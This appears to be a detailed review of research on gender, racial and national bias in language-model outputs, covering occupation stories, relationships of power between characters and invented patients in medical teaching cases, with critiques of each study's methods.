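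In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied the first OLMo 7B. They collected over three million responses about 220 occupations, using prompts such as "On a typical day, the…" followed by a job. The base model, which had only learned from text, underrepresented women in most jobs. So did its training data, in which only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the share of women in its responses was closer to that in the real workforce. After a further stage, direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it overrepresented women in most jobs.

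The surplus of women is puzzling because the example answers and preference pairs still leaned male. Thaler and colleagues point to a difference within the pairs, where the rejected answers had an average gender imbalance of 20.4% and the accepted ones 12.8%. Preference training pushes a model away from the rejected kind of answer and towards the accepted kind, with no natural stopping point. A model could therefore overshoot and write about a higher proportion of women than appears in any of its training data. This could happen without anyone asking for more women, though the study doesn't prove that it did.

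Overshooting would also explain why the gender split became more even in construction jobs but less even in healthcare support jobs. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each group of jobs was from an even split, on a scale where 0 is even and 0.5 means only one gender. Construction jobs fell from 0.43 in the base model to 0.23 in the final one, while healthcare support jobs rose from 0.02, almost even, to 0.37.

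Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated the exercise with the newer OLMo 3 7B and with actual stories. They used 15 occupations, stated whether the person had attended university, and collected 9,600 narratives in which the model had to supply the gender. A fourth version of the model had also been trained further, by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

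The results are odds ratios. The odds of a female character are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so an even split has odds of 1. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the last stage. A job whose characters were 50% female in the base model's stories would therefore be about 70%, 73% and 76% female in the later versions. The margins of error overlap heavily, so most of the evidence is for the first increase, and the later ones could be noise.

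But OLMo 3's base model already wrote more women than labour statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked. Post-training then enlarged the surplus. It is unclear why the two base models differ. Newer base models may reproduce patterns from earlier chatbots because they learn from a web that contains a lot of chatbot text, but neither study tested this.

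The fine-tuning data had no obvious explanation either. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in OLMo 3's roughly two million examples, and most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. However, a count over the whole dataset could miss a strong pattern in the small part that is fiction.

In both studies, a weakness is that the change from the base model to the fine-tuned version combines the effect of training with the effect of a new prompt. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it text to continue and gave the later versions a request or a question. Gadhia and colleagues kept their two wordings very similar, but both wordings listed gender among the details to fill in, which makes the purpose of the test rather easy to guess. The comparison between fine-tuning and preference training avoids the problem of changing prompts, because both versions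 received the same kind of prompt. In the first OLMo, women became overrepresented after preference training.

I would expect post-training to have contributed to the surplus in commercial models too, but nobody outside the companies can check.

 

OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about GPT-4o-mini's training for Mickel and colleagues to identify why it wrote about women more often than GPT-3.5 did. In a footnote to the first version of their study, they say they believe, based on personal communication, that developers already knew about the pattern, though that doesn't mean developers intended it.

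Other comparisons suggest that the effect of post-training depends on the task. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared job recommendations from Llama models and their fine-tuned counterparts, and found that the fine-tuned models came closer to an even gender balance. The result in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) was more like the five-job example. Fine-tuning generally raised the expertise scores of demographic groups but left their order largely unchanged.

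The surplus may also depend on whether a model writes one story at a time. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender difference of about 2% across stories about 25 occupations. With a method meant to reduce bias, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced exactly 12 women and 12 men in 21 of the 25 jobs. If each character's gender were decided by a coin toss, an even split would occur only about 16% of the time, or in four of the 25 jobs, so something was balancing the stories against one another. Chen and colleagues used separate sessions, which prevented such balancing. Even with the bias-reduction method, GPT-4 Turbo wrote more women than men in 68% of the jobs and more men than women in none.

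There is less evidence on newer models. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, analysed more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages and found over 1,500 overrepresented links between social characteristics. This is good evidence that open-ended stories still contain skewed associations, but we can't tell from the total whether female characters still outnumber male ones in most occupations.

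### Female hairdressers and female doctors

An average over 106 jobs can hide large differences between them. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, looked at those differences in GPT-3.5. She chose 66 professions, half of which people rate as typically male and half as typically female, and asked for stories about a day in the life of each worker. If the model had either copied the stereotypes or ignored them, about half of the characters should have been women, but 66% were.

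Nearly all the typically female jobs, including hairdresser, became completely female. All but five of them had no male characters at all. The typically male jobs split into three groups:

- Carpenters, butchers, bartenders and computer programmers stayed male, more so than the human ratings would suggest.
- Bankers, chefs, pilots and professors came out roughly even.
- Doctors, lawyers, dentists, astronauts and research scientists became overwhelmingly female. Women were 97% of the doctors.

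Menz and colleagues found that women made up only 50% of doctors in the same model family, so neither figure should be treated as the definitive share of women among GPT-3.5's doctors.

Spillner noticed that the jobs that changed were mostly prestigious, while many that stayed male were manual. She suggests that the people who rated answers during post-training may have corrected the famous examples of bias, such as the male doctor, and overlooked jobs such as butcher. She also says the model may have picked up the pattern from short stories online. Mickel and colleagues found much the same split in newer models, where the share of women among plumbers, carpenters, technicians and janitors barely changed.

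Part of this pattern could arise even if nobody overlooked anything. Suppose post-training multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by 3.14 in every job, as in OLMo 3's final version. A job that starts at 40% women rises to 68%, but a job that starts at 2% rises only to 6%. Lawyers would go from mostly men to mostly women while carpenters remained almost all men, even though the odds had changed by the same factor in both jobs.

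A uniform shift can't explain everything, though, because it would preserve the order of the jobs. GPT-3.5 separated programmers from research scientists even though people rate both as typically male. Prestige may have an independent effect. In Gadhia and colleagues' stories, stating that a person had attended university roughly doubled the odds that the model would make that person a woman, with the occupation held fixed.

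### How the stories describe the women

Mickel and colleagues found that models describe women and men differently even when the prompt mentions neither. They based this on a score that compares lists of distinguishing words. For such prompts, the words for female engineers in GPT-4o-mini's output included "empowered" and "young", and those for male engineers included "startup" and "technical". Using a program that represents words as points in space, with words of similar use close together, they measured whether these lists were closer to the lists from prompts that asked for women or from prompts that asked for men.

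The score may exaggerate the difference. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns before comparing the lists, but the words they published for software engineers still include first names, such as Ellie and Luna for women and Jason and Nate for men. Women's names tend to lie near other women's names, so including names would push the score in the same direction as stereotyped descriptions.

The words in the stories are better evidence. Mickel and colleagues sorted them into groups of similar meaning and picked out 30 groups that recurred across jobs in every model and were at least 50% more common for one gender. Most of the 30 were more common for women. One contained "woman" and "female", and there was no matching group for men. The models often mentioned that a character was a woman but rarely that a character was a man, although no one had asked about gender.

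GPT-3.5's biographies of surgeons can be similar whether or not the prompt requests a woman. In one example of each, the surgeon is a Dr. Sarah, described as a trailblazer and praised for her compassion and mentoring. Only the biography whose prompt requested a woman explicitly describes her as a woman in a male-dominated profession.

Some differences did not follow the stereotype. In the first version of the study, words about appearance and care distinguished women more often, but words about family distinguished men. Although the stories included more women, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 wrote no nonbinary characters in any of the 63 occupations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote none in 35 of them.

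Gadhia and colleagues found that when the prompt stated a gender, post-training made OLMo 3's stories about men more varied in content, by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. Stories about women gained only 0.27 after fine-tuning and showed no reliable gain after the later stages. That disadvantage disappeared when the model supplied the gender itself. These results don't contradict those of Mickel and colleagues, because variety and stereotyping are separate properties. For example, stories about female engineers can all have different plots and still mention empathy more often than the stories about men.

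## Race and power in stories of school, work and love

The occupation audits looked at one character at a time, so they could count the surgeons but not show who the patients were. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) examined the relationships between characters. Between August and November 2023, the researchers collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words, 100,000 each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Google's PaLM 2. No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexuality. When one character helped another, the helper usually had a name typical of white Americans, and characters with other names were far more likely to need help than to give it.

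A fuller 2025 version of the study, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, has almost the same numbers (one ratio moved from 83.5 to 83.8) but more careful wording. It replaces "harms of omission" with "patterns of omission", and its abstract no longer describes the stereotypes as known to trigger psychological harm. A journal version followed in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

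### Two prompts for each situation

Shieh and colleagues chose 50 everyday situations: 15 school subjects, 15 occupations, and 20 situations between partners, friends or siblings. They wrote two prompts for each and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from every model. These are three of the pairs:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with unequal roles |
|---|---|---|
| School | An American student who excels in science class | An American star student who mentors a struggling student |
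| Work | An American doctor who works an overtime shift | An American doctor who cares for a patient in need |
| Love | Two American partners who go on a date | An American person who pays the bill on a date |

In the right-hand column, one character has the skill, money or authority and the other depends on it. Shieh and colleagues call them the dominant and subordinate characters. If race had nothing to do with the roles, each racial group would appear in each role equally often.

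The neutral prompts are an imperfect control. The neutral school and work prompts have only one character, so the unequal prompts add a second person as well as a difference in power. The neutral student also already excels, so a group missing from those stories is missing from success stories in particular. Comparing the two characters within the unequal stories avoids both problems, and most of the study's important results come from that comparison.

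### From a first name to a race

About 91% of the stories refer to people by first name only. Shieh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 150 hand-labelled examples so that it could extract names and gendered words. About 98% of what it extracted from 4,600 test stories was correct. The researchers took gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "boyfriend", and in the romantic stories they inferred the couple's orientation from the partners' genders.

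The researchers estimated characters' race from their names, using Florida voter records in which 27 million people state their own race. In those records, 72.3% of people named Maria are Hispanic, so each fictional Maria counts as 0.723 of a Latino character, and the remaining 0.277 is divided among other groups. This method, called fractional counting, avoids treating every Maria as Latina and every John as white. The records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated the figures for those groups from the names and countries of people on Wikipedia.

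First names are a rough guide to race. Florida has many older residents and a distinctive history of Cuban migration, both of which affect its names. A more basic problem is that a name shows only what it tends to signal. John is 88% white in these records, but plenty of Black Americans are named John, and a reader could imagine the character either way. Names such as Priya and Ahmed may also suggest a recent immigrant as much as a race. (A user's own name can matter too, but these prompts contained none.)

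### Who is missing

Shieh and colleagues measure omission with the *representation ratio*, which is a group's share of the characters in the neutral stories divided by its share of the US population. In GPT-3.5's school stories, 71.0% of the characters were white by fractional count. White people made up 59.3% of the population in 2021, so the ratio is about 1.20. PaLM 2's love stories had the highest share of white characters, at 84.1%, which gives a ratio of 1.42.

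In the workplace stories, white characters appeared 1.34 times as often as their population share would predict, based on the median across the five models. Every other group had a ratio below 1, and Middle Eastern and North African characters had the lowest, at 0.22.

Pacific Islanders apparently did best of the underrepresented groups in stories about work, with a ratio of 0.66. But the models produced almost no names that were more than 24% likely to belong to a Pacific Islander. The ratio must come from adding up small fractions of common names, so it doesn't show that readers would find Pacific Islanders in the stories. Almost no names were more than 10% likely to belong to a Native American. Many Native Americans have first names that are common across the country, so a count of names would miss them even if the models wrote about them often. Shieh and colleagues therefore also searched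 for words such as "Native American" and the names of particular nations. They found few matches, and none for most of the nations.

The gender balance was close to even, with a median ratio of 1.07 for women, a much smaller surplus than Chen and colleagues found in later models. Nonbinary characters had a ratio of 0.10, and fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

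According to the abstract of the 2025 version, the models are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit or subordinate" minority characters. The median ratios don't support this for omission. The lowest is 0.04, for couples in which both partners are nonbinary, which means these couples are underrepresented by a factor of 25. On this measure, no racial group is underrepresented by as much as a factor of five. The figures in the hundreds and thousands come from the unequal stories.

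### Who helps whom at work

For those stories, Shieh and colleagues define the *subordination ratio* as a group's share of subordinate characters divided by its share of dominant ones. A ratio above 1 means the group's characters need help more often than they give it.

The name Maria shows how this works. The five models wrote 75,000 workplace stories with unequal roles (15 prompts, 1,000 stories each, five models). Maria was the subordinate character in 4,087 of them, or 5.4%, and the dominant one in 333, or 0.44%. Dividing 4,087 by 333 gives 12.3. These are the counts for several common names:

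| Name | Neutral | Dominant | Subordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 11,307 | 9,659 | 2,872 | 0.30 |
| Sarah | 8,731 | 6,822 | 5,193 | 0.76 |
| Maria | 696 | 333 | 4,087 | 12.3 |
| Jamal | 1 | 1 | 154 | 154 |
| Juan | 4 | 0 | 186 | – |
| Priya | 0 | 0 | 490 | – |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 46 | – |

The name Jamal helps separate race from immigration because 73.4% of people with that name in the Florida records are Black, and it doesn't usually suggest a recent immigrant. The models still made Jamal the client or patient 154 times and the professional once.

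For whole groups, the fractional counts give milder results. White men had a median ratio of 0.69 at work, and Asian women had 3.75. The ratio for Asian men, 0.86, was not significantly different from 1. Women in general were more often subordinate at work, even though the neutral stories contained slightly more women than men. As in Menz and colleagues' stories about arrogant surgeons, the roles women had could not be inferred from their total number.

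Fractional counting pulls these group ratios towards 1, because every character named John adds a fraction to the counts of Black, Latino and Asian characters. Shieh and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio using only names at least 1% likely to belong to a group, then at least 2%, and so on up to 100%, and took the median. By this measure, Asian women in Claude 2.0's workplace stories had a ratio of 352, and Middle Eastern and North African men in PaLM 2's had 351. Across all models, both binary genders and the three areas of life, minority characters were mostly subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations, compared with 1 of 30 for white characters.

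"Subordinate" covers very different situations. A struggling employee may look less capable than a mentor, but anyone can become a patient, and needing a doctor doesn't reflect badly on a character. (Teaching cases about patients raise separate questions about race, because disease rates matter there.) Shieh and colleagues also test the ratios only against 1, the value expected if race and role were unrelated. Some real American workplaces would also have ratios different from 1. Real inequality might plausibly explain a ratio of 1.5, but not one of 154.

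### School and love

In the school stories, the pattern depended on both race and gender. White girls and women had a median ratio of 0.25, meaning they were four times as common among star students as among struggling ones. Asian girls and women also tended to be stars (0.45), while Asian boys and men were mostly strugglers (7.70). Combining the two genders would have hidden this reversal. The result for Asian boys and men contradicts the American stereotype of Asians as high achievers.

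The strongest school result concerns Maria again. She was the struggling student in 13,580 of 75,000 stories, or 18%, and the star in 364.

In the models' 14,282 love stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances, the man was dominant in 66.4%. In all 32 stories involving finances in which a nonbinary character named Alex had a partner, Alex depended on the partner's money.

### Very large ratios and very small counts

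The study's most quoted number is 1,308.6, the ratio for Latino boys and men in Claude 2.0's school stories. Shieh and colleagues report in an extended abstract from October 2025 that Juan was a struggling student 1,380 times in Claude's stories and a star student once. The ratio covers many names, but Juan probably accounts for most of it.

A ratio with a denominator of 1 is very unstable. If Claude had written three star students named Juan instead of one, the ratio for that name would have fallen from 1,380 to 460. The standard 95% interval, calculated on a logarithmic scale as in the study, runs from about 190 to 9,800. The small count makes "1,300 times" a rough estimate, but it is no reason to doubt the direction of the result, since even 190 would be an extreme imbalance.

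The ratio is undefined when the count it divides by is zero. For single names, the researchers handled this with Laplace smoothing, which usually means adding one to each count. Priya's counts of 490 and 0 in the work stories would become 491 and 1, a ratio of 491. Adding a half instead would nearly double the ratio, to 981, even though the stories are the same.

The sample is also less varied than its half a million stories suggest. Each model wrote 15,000 unequal workplace stories from only 15 prompts. With the correlation of 0.05 from the earlier example, those stories would provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. The largest ratios would still be far too large to explain by chance, but chance might explain a small difference, such as the ratio of 1.07 for women.

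The models also differed in how they used particular names. PaLM 2 used Amari, a name whose bearers are 86.4% Black, for star students 1,251 times and for struggling students twice.

### Rescuers and newcomers

Shieh and colleagues also read samples of the stories and sorted them by stereotype. One common type is the *white saviour*, a white character who shows their goodness by rescuing someone from another group. In a Claude 2.0 story, Jamal loses his job and can't feed his three children. A social worker named Sara arranges food deliveries, free meals and a payment plan for the electricity, and Jamal thanks her. The rescue came from the prompt, which specified a social worker helping a client in need, but the model chose the client's name and gave him nothing to do except be grateful.

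The other main type is the *perpetual foreigner*, a person others treat as an outsider no matter how long they or their family have lived in the country. GPT-4 wrote about Ahmed, a bad-tempered engineering student from Cairo who needs Charlie's help with his English and his equations. In a Claude 2.0 story, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class. John, the star student, tutors her, even though Spanish is her first language.

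Stories can apply the stereotype even to people who aren't foreign. In one GPT-4 story, an American doctor treats an Inuit elder in an Alaskan village, and the narrator praises the doctor for looking beyond borders, though Alaska is part of the United States. Twelve of the 13 Inuit characters in the collection were patients of this kind. Of the 19 Native American characters in dominant roles, 18 were teaching a traditional hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

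These readings involve judgment, and some go beyond the text of the stories. Shieh and colleagues describe Jamal as a single father, but the story never mentions whether he has a partner. The 2024 version cites "slow" as a word that makes Maria seem unintelligent, but the sentence is about her slowly gaining confidence. The 2025 version drops that example. The name counts don't depend on these interpretations, so they are the stronger evidence.

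### The word "American"

All the prompts contain the word "American", and in the unequal ones it describes only the dominant character. Asking for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student" could imply that the struggling student is from somewhere else. Models may have produced some of the characters named Maria and Ahmed to contrast with the American character.

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a connection to another country. They found 8,919 in subordinate roles and 145 in dominant ones, a ratio of 61.5. The prompts largely guaranteed this result because the dominant character was already American, so a model could give that character a foreign connection only through ancestry, as with a Mexican-American doctor. Of the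 145 dominant characters, 42% had a connection to Italy, and nearly all of these appeared in stories about teaching someone to cook Italian food.

The differences between countries are more informative, because the prompts did not favour any country. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries by which of 150 possible roles their characters appeared in. The last column below converts entropy, their measure of variety, into the number of equally common roles that would give the same entropy.

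| Characters' countries | Most common role | Share in that role | Equivalent number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee with a software developer as mentor | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and four others | Doctor's patient | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Nurse's patient | 50.5% | 8 |
| France, Italy, Japan, Brazil and ten others | Friend learning a life skill | 19.5% | 19 |
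| Mexico, China, South Korea and four others | Struggling student in a language class | 17.7% | 25 |

Characters from France or Brazil were usually friends or partners, while more than half of those from Haiti or Kenya were patients. The table also suggests that Priya's 490 subordinate roles at work came largely from the one prompt about a software developer. If so, the very high ratios for Asian women at work depend heavily on that prompt.

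To test whether the models elevate whatever nationality the prompt mentions, Nguyen and colleagues wrote new prompts that put people from 195 countries in the dominant role. They collected 292,500 stories from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. When the dominant character was from the United States, the other character was identifiably foreign in 21 of 1,500 stories, or 1.4%. The next highest country was the Netherlands, with 6. The average across all countries except the United States was about 0.05%. Mentioning a nationality therefore doesn't usually make a model turn the other character into a foreigner, but mentioning the United States sometimes does. It's unclear how often this would happen if the prompt mentioned no country, which is the comparison most needed to interpret Shieh and colleagues' results.

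### Newer models

The same experiment gives some evidence of change since 2023. GPT-4.1 Nano made the subordinate character foreign in 1.4% of stories, compared with 3.6% of the 250,000 comparable stories by the five older models, although the new wording, "from the United States" instead of "American", may have contributed to the difference. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference because they use a figure of 1.8% for the older models. That figure is a share of all 500,000 older stories, half of which came from neutral prompts.

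Its stories still differed by region. Nguyen and colleagues looked for phrases that distinguished stories set in the 135 developing countries of the UN's Group of 77 from stories set elsewhere. "Mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of the developing countries, while "final exam" and "star student" were typical of the others. Mango trees are common in many of these developing countries, so that phrase is weak evidence of stereotyping. The school phrases are stronger evidence, because both sets of countries had the same prompts about school.

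No one appears to have repeated the analysis of race and names on the strongest models of 2026. For *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (June 2026), McKenna and Tshuma gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men in the stories tended to get plans and ambitions, women got emotions and caregiving, and familiar racial patterns appeared too. This suggests that the problem persists, but there were too few prompts for four products to show how large it is. In its much larger collection of stories, Giskard found that harmful stereotypes varied with the language of the prompt and tended to target groups that are prominent where that language is spoken. American racial categories would miss many of these groups.

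### Classroom stories and psychological harm

*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel et al., 2024) focuses on 150,000 classroom stories from five models. Shieh and colleagues' collection has the same number of school stories, and the two research teams overlap. Vassel and colleagues measured which students appear in the stories, which ones struggle and what stereotypes surround them. They inferred the psychological harm from earlier research on people.

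Shieh and colleagues set out this inference in more detail in the 2025 version of their study. They rely partly on stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group can worsen their performance on a test. In one experiment they cite, the reminders were words such as "kimono", "chopsticks" and "Wong". In another, women studying science, mathematics or engineering felt a weaker sense of belonging after watching a video in which most of the professionals were men. Shieh and colleagues argue that names such as Priya and Jamal could have similar effects. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a character's name in a 100-word story is a different stimulus from a list of stereotyped words, and the researchers state that they did not directly examine people's exposure to the stories.

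If fictional students influence real ones, the effects would probably vary between groups. Girls were generally the star students in every subject, including mathematics, which contradicts the stereotype that mathematics is for boys. But while a white girl reading these stories would often find a character like herself doing well, a girl named Maria would usually find a character with her name being tutored.

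## Invented patients in medical teaching cases

In the workplace stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, a link between a character's race and the role of patient was a sign of bias. Teaching cases for medical students are harder to judge because some diseases are more common in some groups, and cases that spread every disease evenly would be inaccurate. Models exaggerate many of the real differences found in disease statistics and reverse a few.

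### Why teachers want invented patients

A clinical vignette is a short account of a patient and their illness. It usually gives the patient's age and sex and, in the United States, often their race. Teachers use vignettes in class and to introduce multiple-choice questions in exams. A language model can invent a patient in seconds, which could help with shortages of both exam questions and patients. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Andrew and Montalbano, 2025) describes a growing demand on teaching staff for new exam questions as old ones go out of date. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) reports that the British government wants to double medical school places to 15,000 a year by 2031, but there are too few clinical placements where students can meet real patients.

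A set of teaching cases can mislead students about who gets a disease in a way that a single case can't. Students may meet few real patients with an uncommon disease, so they learn partly from these cases whom to suspect of having it. For example, if every case of sarcoidosis (a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs and other organs) features a Black woman, a student might later suspect the disease too readily in Black women and too late in white men. The researchers who audited these cases did not test students, so this harm is plausible but unproven.

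### A thousand patients per disease

*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the audit that most later researchers copied. It covers 18 conditions of three kinds. Some, such as COVID-19, affect different groups at similar rates. Others, such as multiple sclerosis, have known biological links to sex or ancestry. The rest, such as tuberculosis and HIV, have real or perceived links to geography or poverty.

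The researchers wrote ten prompts for different kinds of text, such as a case report or a one-line summary, and ran each prompt 100 times per disease. That gave 1,000 patients per disease and 18,000 in all. Every prompt asked for the patient's demographic details, so the researchers could read race and gender directly instead of guessing them from names. They then compared the patients with US disease statistics from published research.

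GPT-4's patients differed significantly from the statistics in almost every comparison. The table shows some of the largest gaps, with real figures from US studies cited in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

| Condition | Group | GPT-4's patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Black | 97% | 38% |
| Sarcoidosis | Women | 84% | 64% |
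| Rheumatoid arthritis | Women | 97% | 66% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 96% | 76% |

When a group's share of patients is close to 100%, the percentage understates how much the group's risk is exaggerated. Black people make up about 12% of the US population, so if 38% of sarcoidosis patients are Black, a Black person's risk is a little over four times everyone else's. GPT-4 made 966 of 1,000 sarcoidosis patients Black. A student who treated those patients as a fair sample would conclude that a Black person's risk is about 200 times everyone else's.

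For conditions that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, GPT-4 invented mostly male patients. It invented too few Hispanic and Asian patients overall, but too many with hepatitis B and tuberculosis, two diseases that people stereotypically associate with them.

Zack and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. When they told GPT-4 that the teacher was in Canada or Norway, it wrote more white patients for most diseases, although Canada is more racially diverse than the United States. Asking it to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. Asking it to avoid bias led it to write too many women and Black patients for all the diseases, regardless of who actually gets them.

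### Reasoning models

Many models newer than GPT-4 write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by repeating the audit with two reasoning models from January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. They used the same 18 conditions, ten prompts and 100 runs, and collected 36,000 vignettes.

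They define *misrepresentation* as a group's share of the model's cases minus its share of real cases. If 60% of a model's HIV patients are Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the misrepresentation is +20 percentage points. They consider a difference of more than 20 points in either direction large enough to matter in practice.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients (points) | 15 | 44 | 31 |
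| Conditions more than 20 points off for some race | 67% | 78% | 89% |
| Conditions more than 20 points off for gender | 67% | 56% | 67% |

Black patients were overrepresented in o3-mini's cases by a median of 44 points, meaning that their share was at least 44 points too high in about half of the conditions. Women were underrepresented by a median of 27 points in o3-mini's cases and 23 in DeepSeek-R1's.

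The table gives no sign that reasoning helped, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning made things worse. The race percentages represent 12, 14 and 16 of 18 conditions, so the differences are small. The GPT-4 figures also come from the earlier study, not from a new run with the same prompts. The new prompts specified a US population, which should have brought the patients closer to US statistics, so Docking and colleagues consider their comparison conservative. The jump in the median for Black patients is stronger evidence that reasoning made things worse.

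The 20-point threshold works badly for small groups. If 5% of the people with a disease are Asian, a model that never writes an Asian patient is only 5 points off and passes. The median misrepresentation of Asian patients was between −4 and −5 points in both models, which could mean that Asian patients were almost absent from the cases for many conditions. DeepSeek-R1 overrepresented Asian patients by 47 points in one condition, while o3-mini didn't overrepresent them in any, so the stereotype about hepatitis B in GPT-4's cases does not appear in every model.

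### Heart patients

GPT-4 made most of its fictional doctors women in the stories that Menz and colleagues collected, but most of its fictional heart patients in another study were men. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same ten prompts to 15 cardiovascular conditions and collected 15,000 cases each from GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients, compared with about 50% of real ones. They were overrepresented in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points.

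Doctors have long missed heart disease in women or mistaken it for anxiety. Teaching cases that nearly always feature men could reinforce these errors.

GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4, but its average error was still about 18 percentage points, down from at least 28. It overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. If errors in opposite directions cancelled out, the result would be a net lean towards men of about 9 points, but an opposite error in another disease doesn't help a student learning about this one. Men made up 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients, compared with about 61% of real ones.

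*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese models and found a similar bias. Their cases overrepresented patients who were male, highly educated, well paid and Han, the majority ethnic group in China. In one model's cases of high blood pressure, 79.2% of the patients were men, compared with 42.4% in national data.

Invented patients can be mostly men even when the prompt names no disease. Veenhuizen and O'Malley asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini for 250 British patients each. Men made up 64.7% of GPT-3.5's patients and 92.8% of GPT-4o mini's, although GPT-4o mini wrote more women than men in the occupation stories of Chen and colleagues. GPT-4o mini's 250 patients had only nine full names among them, and 186 were called John. Neither model wrote anyone under 25 or over 56. According to the census, people under 25 or over 59 make up 53% of the population of England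 and Wales, so this age range excludes more than half of people there, including the older people most likely to need a doctor.

### How a disease gets a typical patient

Models might learn these associations from text that mentions a disease and a group together. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched an open collection of web pages, books and articles built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model. For each mention of the 18 diseases, they checked whether a word for a race or gender appeared within 50 words on either side.

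Only about 8% of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those terms, 45.7% referred to Black people and 37.7% to white people, who make up about 58% of the US population. This may be partly because writers often leave a white person's race unstated, as Cheng and colleagues noted about American texts in general. The vignette prompts require the model to state a race, so it may rely on the minority of passages that state one.

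How often a group and a disease appear together in training text can't fully explain GPT-4's invented patients. GPT-4's excess of Black patients was larger than the excess in the text, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. For tuberculosis, Hispanic people appeared too rarely in the text, yet GPT-4 invented too many Hispanic patients. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may connect a group to a disease through a third idea, such as poverty. Their method also has gaps, partly because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data. It can mistake the colour black for a mention of Black people, and it counts "He discovered ovarian cancer" as a link between men and ovarian cancer.

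Ahsan and colleagues looked inside a model instead. They used an early version of the open model OLMo, which had its own strong skews: 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients were women, and 74% of its hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 21% of real ones. A language model processes each word through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers wanted to find the activations that carry the patient's gender, so they moved them from one prompt to another:

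1. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded the activations for the word "Male" at one layer.
2. They asked for a vignette about multiple sclerosis and, at the end of the disease's name, replaced that layer's activations with the recorded ones.
3. They let the model write the vignette and checked whether the patient had become a man.

The replacement at layer 18, in the middle of the model, had no effect at normal strength but made every patient a man at double strength. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42, became Mr. John Smith, aged 45, with the same other illnesses. Activations from the words "prostate cancer" worked as well as those from "Male". They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nurse and secretary.

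The experiment suggests that the model associates a gender with a disease as soon as it processes the disease's name, before it writes anything about the patient. It doesn't show where the association came from, and because the intervention needed double strength, it may not reflect how the model normally works. Information about race seemed to be spread across more of the model, since changing the patient's race required replacing activations at several layers, and even then the effect was weaker. The experiment also tested only one model, which is old.

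Causes seem easier to find in reasoning models, because they write out their reasoning. Docking and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes. The model often justified a patient's race or gender by noting that the disease is "more prevalent in" some group, without giving any figures. Docking and colleagues suggest that stating such associations may strengthen them, which would explain why the reasoning models did worse than GPT-4. To test this, researchers would need to run the same model with its reasoning on and off.

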